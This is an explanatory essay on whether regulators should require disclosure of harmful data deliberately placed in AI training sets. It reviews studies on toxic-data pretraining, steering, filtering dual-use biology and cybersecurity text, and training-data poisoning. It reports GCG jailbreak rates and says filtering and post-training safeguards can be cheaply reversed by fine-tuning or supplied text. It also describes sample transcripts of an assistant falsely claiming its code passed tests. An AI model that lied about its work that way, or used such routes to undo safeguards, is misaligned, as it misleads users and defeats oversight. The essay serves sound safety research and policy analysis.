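# Should Regulators Require Disclosure of Harmful Data Deliberately Used to Train AI Models?

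## What counts as deliberate harmful data, and what disclosure can mean

Training-data disclosure means telling people outside an AI company what material the company used to build a model. The European Union and California both require some form of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the pressure for such rules has come from worries about copyright, privacy and data quality. In a less familiar case, a developer deliberately includes harmful material in the training data, expecting it to make the model safer or more capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI safety researchers, cites evidence that harmful data in the first stage of training sometimes improves a model's safety and sometimes damages it. If the practice can help, there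 is a case for allowing it, and someone then has to decide who should know about it.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper that counts phrases in training sets, uses an estimate of four characters per token. Different models split text differently, so token counts are often approximate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. For most of its sources, the paper relies on the counts posted on each dataset's public page, which came from different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens).

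Developers collect far more text than they use, and they filter out chosen kinds of material before training. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes the usual tools for removing toxic text: lists of blocked web addresses, lists of blocked words, and classifiers, which are small models that score each document. The developer picks a threshold and drops every document that scores above it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they began with 252.6 billion web documents for a model whose training data anyone can download. Filters for spam, adult sites, repetition, odd length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Nobody can read that many documents, so developers choose content mostly through rules, scores and sources.

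Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the right token more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular training in how to treat a user. Developers provide that training in the next stage, post-training, by training the base model on example answers and rewarding or penalising its outputs according to human ratings or automatic checks. Much of the data for post-training is now synthetic, meaning that an AI model produced it.

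Pretraining and post-training are not sharply separated. Droste and colleagues mixed question-and-answer material of the kind normally used in post-training, including a safety subset, into the later part of pretraining. A disclosure rule that covers only one stage could miss data that the developer had moved to the other.

### Four kinds of harmful material

Toxic data is abusive, hateful or obscene material that is lawful to hold in most places, such as a forum post that heaps racial slurs on another user. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) counts text that is profane, explicit, insulting or threatening, while *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, repeats a common definition based on whether rude language would drive someone out of a discussion. Neither definition separates abuse from writing about abuse. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried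 to make this distinction in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, which labels a page that promotes self-harm "toxic" and a clinical page about it "topical". They put toxic pages at 2.1 to 4.1% of large web datasets and topical pages at 3.4 to 10.6%. Their toxic category is broader than abuse, though, and includes health disinformation and guides to fraud.

Hazardous data, such as a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus, could help someone cause serious physical or digital harm. But much of this material is also ordinary science. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it dual-use information and notes that some biology protocols can be used for both harmless and harmful experiments.

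Misbehaviour examples are texts that show an AI lying, cheating or giving harmful help, such as a transcript in which an assistant tells a user that its code passed every test when it never ran the tests. AI systems often write these texts. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added AI-written documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of different models, at about 1% of all tokens, to see how the models' behaviour would change.

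Illegal data is material that is a crime to possess, above all images of child sexual abuse. It differs from other harmful data because the developer has committed an offence before any training starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that common pretraining datasets have contained illegal content, and argues that companies should share filters for abuse images and bioweapon protocols because no developer benefits from having either. This is easy to accept for abuse images, but bioweapon protocols are the extreme end of a wide range of biology data, and the argument doesn't settle whether a developer benefits from having a virology journal.

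### Unnoticed, noticed, deliberate

Most harmful material enters training data without developers choosing it. The developers of the model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) assembled about 450 billion tokens from four public sources and relied on the filters the sources' creators had already applied. They added three filters: one for educational value, one for permissive licences and small files in the code collection, and one to remove empty documents. None of the three screens for abuse or hazards, so whatever the earlier filters missed went through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can also plant text in training data by posting in public comment sections.

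A developer may also know that the data contains harmful material and train on it anyway. Perhaps an audit found that 3% of the pages were toxic, but a stricter filter would have removed too much good text. This developer keeps the toxic pages knowingly, but not because they are toxic.

Deliberate inclusion means adding harmful material, giving it extra weight or exempting it from a filter because of its expected effect on the model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues openly added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan to the training data to test whether toxicity would become easier to suppress later.

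A hard case for the definition is a developer that loosens its toxicity filter because the filter is deleting medical pages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters, and its annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence explained how warts are scraped for examination. (There were only two annotators, and the 500 sentences over-represented cases where automated systems disagreed, so the percentage is a poor estimate for the web as a whole.) *Toxicity of the Commons* notes that blocking pornography also removes text associated with LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. Loosening the filter brings back the medical pages along with some abuse. The developer has not deliberately included that abuse, even if it noticed it, because the abuse is a by-product of restoring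 the medical pages.

A developer also includes harmful data deliberately if it exempts an abusive forum from the filter so that the model learns current slang, even though that purpose has nothing to do with safety. The slang and the abuse are in the same posts, and the developer chose those posts for their effect on the model. It might still argue, as in the medical case, that it wanted the slang and only tolerated the abuse. But in the medical case the useful and abusive pages are different documents, which a better filter would separate.

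The third hard example is giving a batch of data double weight, usually by training the model on it twice. The data tables for Soofi S list how many times each source was repeated. Droste and colleagues state that any number above one marks deliberate up-sampling, while zero marks a source they evaluated and rejected. A developer that doubles a batch of harmful text for the sake of its effect has included it deliberately, even if every page was already in the web crawl. Automatic weighting is different because a page can be repeated without anyone deciding that it should be. Ettinger and colleagues repeated web pages up to seven times according to a quality score, so a harmful but well-written page could in principle have been repeated this way. Weighting can also happen inside the training algorithm, which leaves the dataset unchanged, and Shen and colleagues found no transparency requirement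 that covers this.

In each of these examples, the answer depends on why the developer used the data. Two companies could hold identical files, one by accident and the other on purpose, and a regulator could not distinguish them from a complete list of the files.

### To whom, when and in how much detail

Disclosure can mean informing the public, a regulator, an independent auditor, or a business customer that builds products on the model. Under EU law, developers of general-purpose models publish a summary and keep a fuller file for the authorities. Organisations deploying systems that the law classes as high-risk must also receive information about the datasets. The choice of recipient matters most for hazardous data, because a developer can give a regulator a list of sensitive papers without revealing it to potential attackers. It also matters for trade secrets, which the *International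 AI Safety Report 2026* accepts as a sometimes valid reason for withholding information, while noting that secrecy makes independent study harder.

The timing of disclosure is a separate choice. A developer could report before training begins, when the model goes on sale, after each major update, or only when someone asks following an accident. European privacy law already requires organisations to tell people the purpose of collecting their personal data when they collect it. Notice before training, unlike notice at release, gives a regulator the chance to object before the model has learned from the material.

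Shen and colleagues provide a useful scale for how much detail a disclosure gives. The lowest level is a description of the dataset itself (size, sources, filtering, use of synthetic data) and of its supply chain, such as who collected the data, under what licence and with which vendors. These descriptions vary widely in detail. According to Droste and colleagues, many developers who release a model's weights publish little more than a total token count. Droste and colleagues list every source of their own data with its size and number of repeats, but they describe one source only in aggregate, a commercially licensed archive of 193 million German press articles that they are not allowed to redistribute.

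The next level is a yes-or-no query about whether a specific book, web page or code file is in the training data. Shen and colleagues report that no current policy requires developers to answer such queries. A query would help a novelist who suspects that a company used her novel, but it would not help someone who doesn't know what to ask about, as is usually the case with harmful material.

A sample goes further, because the outsider sees actual data. If the developer chooses the sample, it can pick harmless passages, whereas a random sample gives every part of the dataset a chance to appear. Shen and colleagues also place at this level the instructions that a developer used to generate synthetic data. These could reveal more than the output, since an instruction to write a dialogue in which the assistant deceives the user is close to a statement of purpose. Full access is the highest level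 of disclosure. Ettinger and colleagues provide it for Olmo 3, releasing both the 9-trillion-token pool they started from and the 6-trillion-token mix they trained on. Existing laws rarely require more than a description, which is one of several gaps that Shen and colleagues identify between what the laws aim to do and what they require.

### The test mixture

An invented case makes it possible to compare disclosure rules on equal terms. A developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of text, 8 trillion of them from public datasets. It deliberately includes:

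- (A) a public archive of abusive forum posts, 5 billion tokens long;
- (B) a licensed collection of virology and toxicology papers, given extra weight;
- (C) millions of AI-written transcripts of an assistant lying and cheating, marked as bad.

Batch A contains toxic data, batch B contains hazardous data, and batch C contains examples of misbehaviour. The mixture deliberately excludes illegal data, because the first legal requirement for such material is that nobody possess it.

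The archive in A comes to about 20 billion characters, or 0.05% of the mixture. A share that small can still be reported. The published composition of Olmo 3's pretraining data lists Wikipedia and Wikibooks on their own line, at 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04%. A random sample of 10,000 passages of equal length from the test mixture would contain about five from the archive. A reader who found them might draw no conclusion, because abuse is already common in web text. If the 8 trillion public tokens were toxic at the rate that Mendu and colleagues measured for web pages, they would include between 170 and 330 billion tokens of toxic text, at least thirty times as much as A. A statement that the data contains some offensive content would therefore be true of this model and nearly every other one.

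A disclosure of B could easily omit the extra weight. If the model sees a collection of 2 billion tokens three times, the collection takes up 6 billion tokens of training, and a description that gives only its original size would hide the developer's most revealing choice, which was to repeat it. The licence may also prevent the developer from showing the papers to anyone. C has no outside source, so no outsider could recognise a transcript or know to ask about it. At a thousand tokens each, every million transcripts would add a billion tokens. A disclosure that mentioned the lying but left out the mark labelling the transcripts as bad would give a false picture of what the developer was trying to teach.

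Would anyone outside the company learn that A, B or C was in the training data, and that the developer had put it there on purpose? Whether they should may depend on the batch, since publishing the details of B carries a risk that publishing the details of A does not.

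## Abusive forum posts added to pretraining

Batch A of the test mixture, the archive of abusive forum posts, resembles the data in a real experiment. When Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to the pretraining data of small language models, the base models produced more abuse, but the researchers could then suppress it more thoroughly than in models trained without the posts. Developers usually remove harmful data instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes using automated filters to remove sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the pretraining corpus.

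Developers have good reason to filter abusive text out of pretraining data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued a harmless half-sentence with abuse. Given 25 attempts, it did so at least once for 48% of the harmless prompts. Further training on non-toxic web text cut this to 23%, and further training on toxic text raised it to 77%. Three years later, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote less toxic text when trained on filtered data, but were also worse at recognising it. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on data from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents. The strictest filter also lowered question-answering scores by about 2.7% on average, though it removed 39% of the data, which may explain part of the loss.

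### How more abuse could make abuse easier to suppress

Li and colleagues start from the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. A language model turns each token of its input into lists of numbers called activations. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as toxicity as a direction in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap.

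If a concept is rare in the training data, the model's representation of it may overlap heavily with that of a common concept. For example, a model trained on little abusive text might have a direction for toxicity that lies close to its direction for slang. Pushing the activations away from toxicity would then also make the model worse at handling slang. Training on more abusive text could move the two directions further apart, so that developers could suppress toxicity with less damage.

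The paper's measure of this overlap, called entanglement, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between a concept's direction and that of any other concept:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every j other than i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. A score of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and a score of 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as hard to change separately as identical ones. If toxicity and slang overlap by 0.8, pushing an activation 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from slang.

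Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy model with four layers and four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. This gave the model 12 features to fit into four dimensions. For any 12 directions in four dimensions, the highest entanglement score must be at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The researchers then made one source rare and restored its data in steps, training ten models at each step. The rare source's features were at first more entangled than the others, but as its data increased, their scores fell sharply toward the others' average of about 0.8.

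So the extra data made the rare features about as separate as the common ones, which were still far from separate. Because the space was fixed, moving one direction away from its neighbours can also push other directions closer together. The toy model supports adding examples of an underrepresented concept, but it gives no reason to add more once the concept is no longer underrepresented.

### Training on 4chan

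The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about one billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered web crawl, and the toxic text from an archive of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each step, with different random seeds. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

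This design avoids the confound in the filtering experiments but introduces the opposite one, since models trained on more 4chan data also trained on more text. Li and colleagues checked for this effect on general knowledge by comparing models trained on the same number of tokens. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score about 25%, so all of these models did poorly, and the 4chan data made hardly any difference to their scores.

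Li and colleagues also checked whether the model trained with 4chan data had a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They fitted a probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic text from harmless text using only the activations in one part of the model. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. More importantly, the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and the suppression method uses these heads.

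The probes are only indirect evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a direction can separate toxic from harmless text accurately and still overlap with the direction for slang. Li and colleagues did not calculate entanglement for Olmo-1B, and they note that the number of features is hard to estimate outside a toy setting.

### What suppression achieved

To suppress toxicity, Li and colleagues used steering, also called inference-time intervention, which alters a model's activations while it generates text but leaves its weights unchanged. They shifted the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity at one of three strengths. They compared steering with a written instruction to be respectful and with two kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one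 preferred and one rejected.

Each model continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a set of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API, an automated scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The table's last two columns give the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better throughout.

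| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
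| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

With no treatment, the 4chan model is clearly worse than the clean model on both tests. Weak steering reverses the order, lowering the 4chan model's Toxigen score to 16.25 and the clean model's only to 36.30, with almost no increase in loss for either. Even with strong steering, the clean model scores 19.82, and its language is damaged much more than with weak steering.

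The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts and nearly disappears at higher steering strengths. The 4chan model has a toxicity score of 14.28 and a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model has a score of 13.33 and a loss of 2.88 with strong steering, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

The lowest toxicity scores also come from a badly damaged model. Strong steering brings the 4chan model's Toxigen score down to 2.63 but raises its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. That is equivalent to going from about 14 equally likely choices for the next token to about 25. Few developers would accept so large a drop in prediction quality to reduce toxicity that far.

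The DPO result may be more useful, because DPO is an ordinary post-training method and needs no intervention while the model is running. It lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.02 and the clean model's only to 29.67, with very little added loss. On that test, both toxicity and loss were lower with DPO than with medium steering.

Fine-tuning did much less, and Li and colleagues don't say why. Part of the reason is that most of the reduction only cancelled the toxicity that 4chan had added. On Toxigen, fine-tuning lowered the clean model's score by about 2 points and the 4chan model's by about 12, but 8 of those 12 points only offset the increase from 4chan. The fine-tuning data may explain the rest. It consisted of general instruction and coding datasets, which give a model good answers to copy but don't contrast them with abusive ones. The model could learn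 to write like the examples without making much use of its clearer concept of toxicity. DPO also includes rejected answers, which the model is trained to avoid.

Li and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the models, that is, to get them to comply with harmful requests despite their safeguards. They used GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. Without steering, GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language most, so some attacks may have failed only because the model produced poor text.

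### Why about 10% worked best

With steering, toxicity on Toxigen fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues observed this dip but did not derive it. The most likely explanation is that adding 4chan data has two opposing effects. It makes toxicity easier to isolate, but if Olmo-1B behaves like the toy model, most of that gain comes early. It also makes the base model more abusive, at least up to a share of 20%, which leaves more for steering to remove. Past 10%, the second effect probably outweighs the first.

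The 10% figure is rough. Li and colleagues tested shares five percentage points apart, with two models at each, so the true minimum could be somewhat higher or lower. After DPO, the lowest Toxigen score came at 15%. They also selected the 10% model because it did best on Toxigen, which makes its Toxigen results look slightly better than they would on a fresh test. They advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

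### How far the result carries

Olmo-1B and its training set are tiny by current standards. Soofi S was trained on 27 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as Olmo-1B. A larger model has more dimensions but also learns more concepts, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict whether the benefit would grow or shrink. Steering does work on somewhat larger models. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), the toxicity of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B fell steadily as the researchers strengthened a similar intervention. But they did not vary the pretraining data, so their result doesn't show that adding abusive posts would have helped.

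All the toxicity scores for the models' output come from Perspective API. Gehman and colleagues warned that, like many toxicity filters, it tends to flag harmless text by or about minorities. A model that learned to avoid mentioning minorities could therefore score well without being any less hostile. Perspective's ratings matched Gehman and colleagues' own on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of passages by GPT-2. The measurements will also become harder to repeat, because the service will close at the end of December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how toxicity research came to depend on this one proprietary tool.

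The result may not extend to other kinds of harmful data either. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from pretraining and then tried to teach the models to refuse medical questions. When they removed only the medical tokens and kept the rest of each document, the models refused these questions about twice as often as a model trained on everything. Removing whole documents worked badly because those models also refused many ordinary questions.

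Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the toxicity findings. A model only has to detect unfamiliar material to refuse medical questions. Abuse is mostly familiar words used in a hostile way, so a model may need examples to recognise it. If they are right, the case for batch A does not extend to batch B, the virology and toxicology papers.

Finally, the untreated 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one, scoring 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts against 31.15. If a company publishes the base model's weights, or someone steals them, the new user can run the model without steering. DPO changes the weights, so its effect remains when they are copied, but Li and colleagues cite research in which shifting a model's activations overrode DPO's protection. A company therefore takes a smaller risk with batch A if it keeps its model on its own servers than if it releases the model for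 download.

### Filtering, rewriting and labelling

The closest alternative to adding raw abuse is to change harmful text before the model is trained on it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, followed by further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Strict filtering made the final model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of them, compared with 43.8% for the model trained only on text scored 0.

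Adding rewritten versions of the moderately harmful text, with explanations of the danger, lowered the compliance rate to 33.6%. The researchers then turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, which lowered the rate to 25.1%, and into moral lessons, which lowered it to 20.0%. Finally, they inserted a warning marker throughout harmful passages in the training data. As the model wrote, a search procedure discarded continuations likely to be followed by the marker, which lowered the rate to about 8%.

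These results support Li and colleagues' view that a model can benefit from learning about harmful material, but suggest that it need not learn from raw abuse. Rewriting also avoids the main drawback of training on 4chan, since Maini and colleagues report that their method made the base model safer. It complied with 11% of harmful prompts, against 44% for standard pretraining. The comparison between the two studies is loose because Maini and colleagues mostly measured compliance with harmful requests, while Li and colleagues mostly measured abusive language. Neither team tested raw forum posts against rewritten versions of the same posts.

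In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten and marked data to train models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They added this material to the safe text from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe, and those that met the other material after 20% or 60% were the safest. This is the closest available study to a larger test of Li and colleagues' claim, with about 25 times as much text, and it supports the general point about exposure. However, the researchers did not test raw 4chan posts.

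Other results favour simply removing toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly hurt performance. Performance fell just as much when the same number of harmless sentences were removed, but bias did not fall as much. The performance loss therefore came from having less text, which may also be true of the losses in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Rewriting the toxic sentences instead slightly improved performance but did surprisingly little to reduce bias.

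Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with rewriting in *Detoxification for LLM*. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on a hate-speech dataset that an AI model had rewritten. The probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18, and the method also worked on three models of about seven billion parameters. But the classifier that helped to choose the rewritten text also graded the models, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The experiment also used fine-tuning, so it can't show how rewritten text would affect a model pretrained on it from scratch.

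The clearest evidence that harmful data does harm comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on image collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. Unsafe images made up 16.6% of the model's output when the collection contained no unsafe pictures, 20.6% when it contained 1.2%, and 26.4% when it contained 9.6%. The increase appeared only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, and filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. These findings match the untreated rows of Li and colleagues' table, where more toxic data also meant more toxic output. They don't contradict the other rows, since Friedrich and colleagues did not test whether exposure made unsafe output easier to suppress afterwards. Filtering was not a lasting remedy, because further training on entirely safe photographs raised the filtered model's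 unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points.

### What a regulator could infer from toxic data

A regulator who knew only that 4chan posts made up 10% of a model's pretraining data could not tell whether the finished model was abusive. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models with that share scored between 2.63 and 49.50 on Toxigen, depending on what the researchers did after pretraining. Learning that the data contained no toxic text would not help the regulator either, because the model that Maini and colleagues trained on only the safest text complied most often with harmful requests.

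Batch A is even harder to interpret. It makes up 0.05% of the test mixture, far below the 3% threshold for naming a dataset in the EU's public summary, and a hundredth of the smallest share of 4chan data that Li and colleagues tested. Its effect would probably depend on the other 99.95%. If the developer left the ordinary web text unfiltered, that text would contain much more toxic material than A does, and A would hardly change what the model learned. If the developer filtered the web text strictly, A could be most of the abuse in the training data. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need to know how the developer filtered everything else.

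Maini and colleagues propose a "Data Safety Report Card" for every dataset, showing how its documents score for harmfulness and how often different kinds of harmful content occur. Regulators could use it to answer the question about the rest of the data, but it would not show that the developer had chosen A for its effect, or whether the posts were used early or late in training, which mattered in the experiments by Sam and colleagues. The most useful addition would be toxicity scores for both the base model and the finished model, because a large gap between them would indicate heavy reliance on safeguards that someone with the weights might remove.

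## Biology, chemistry and hacking texts that could help an attacker

The virology and toxicology papers in batch B of the test mixture could give a model harmful knowledge, whereas the abusive posts in batch A could make its language abusive. Removing texts from the training data seems to work better against harmful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate that exposure to harmful text helps only with general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any precise facts. A laboratory technique depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents may not learn it.

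### Why developers keep hazardous text

The main reason to keep hazardous text is that it is useful. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that making vaccines and making biological weapons require overlapping knowledge, and that protecting computers takes the same skills as breaking into them.

Developers of cybersecurity models deliberately include text that could help an attacker, and two 2026 papers describe this openly. For *RedSage*, researchers trained a classifier to find security content in a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens. The resulting corpus had about 11.7 billion tokens, and they added 0.7 billion more from specialist sources. For *MiST*, the developers used an AI judge to cut 7,916 blog posts to 2,995, keeping those with "concrete, actionable descriptions of threats, attacker behavior, and real-world incidents"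 and dropping posts that were vague or purely defensive.

Recognising dangerous questions is a weaker reason to train on batch B, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still learn to refuse questions about medicine, the harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. The models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as a model trained on everything, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer may therefore not need batch B if it wants its model to refuse every question about pathogens, but might need it if the model should help with vaccines and refuse other questions about the same virus.

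Developers need hazardous examples to build safety classifiers, but they can keep those examples out of the main model's training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a filter by fine-tuning a small, separate model on labelled harmful and harmless text. They tested it using answers to questions about weapons, written by a version of Claude that does not refuse requests. A company might therefore hold hazardous text to build classifiers, but that need does not explain why it would put batch B into pretraining.

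### What filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology. They used an AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a final stage that concentrates on specialist and higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared about half of them.

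O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two versions on which such shortcuts work less well. In one, the model never sees the four options together, and the researchers check which option the model gives the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the other, which kept the multiple-choice format, filtering lowered scores, but the best post-training methods lowered them slightly more.

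Although the filter dropped about one document in twelve, the models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues warn that filtering may still have changed the models in ways that standard tests miss.

Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they trained pairs of models from scratch with and without the flagged documents. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the experiment shows little about how filtering would affect a model that scores well on such questions.

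One of their filtering attempts failed. The classifier that scored best on AI-written test documents needed too much computing power to run on the whole dataset, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. A developer can therefore truthfully state that it filtered out weapons content even if its filter had no effect.

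Filtering appears to have a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After they removed medical tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, which borders on medicine, and had no measurable effect on their knowledge of more distant subjects.

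Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the same trend in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins barely changed. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, so a filter that works on average may hardly affect some of the viruses it covers.

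O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding material as a safeguard. They had an AI model rewrite the dual-use biology documents with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. This showed no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. A developer that used this technique would deliberately include text that looks hazardous but is false, and a reader would need to know both facts to understand why it was there.

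### How easily someone can undo it

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its safeguards have to withstand further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of text about dual-use biology. The models trained on filtered data resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

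Filtering's advantage over unlearning, a post-training attempt to erase knowledge, depends on the type of filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to reverse token removal as to reverse unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many to reverse whole-document filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50 in computing time, and they restored their own largest model's performance for less than $80. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the right data. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding it to be the harder part for language models, because the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to create. Most protein sequences are public, so data is hardly an obstacle for protein models.

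Filtering also cannot stop a model from using hazardous material that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The risk is smaller if the text is easy to find, since a person could then read it without the model.

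### More options for closed models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave the hazardous knowledge in and control who can access it. Roland and colleagues built this control into pretraining by giving a model a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but updated the shared part of the model only half the time. Deleting a module removed about as much of the knowledge as filtering would have, and one training run replaced five. However, to test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, the researchers used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

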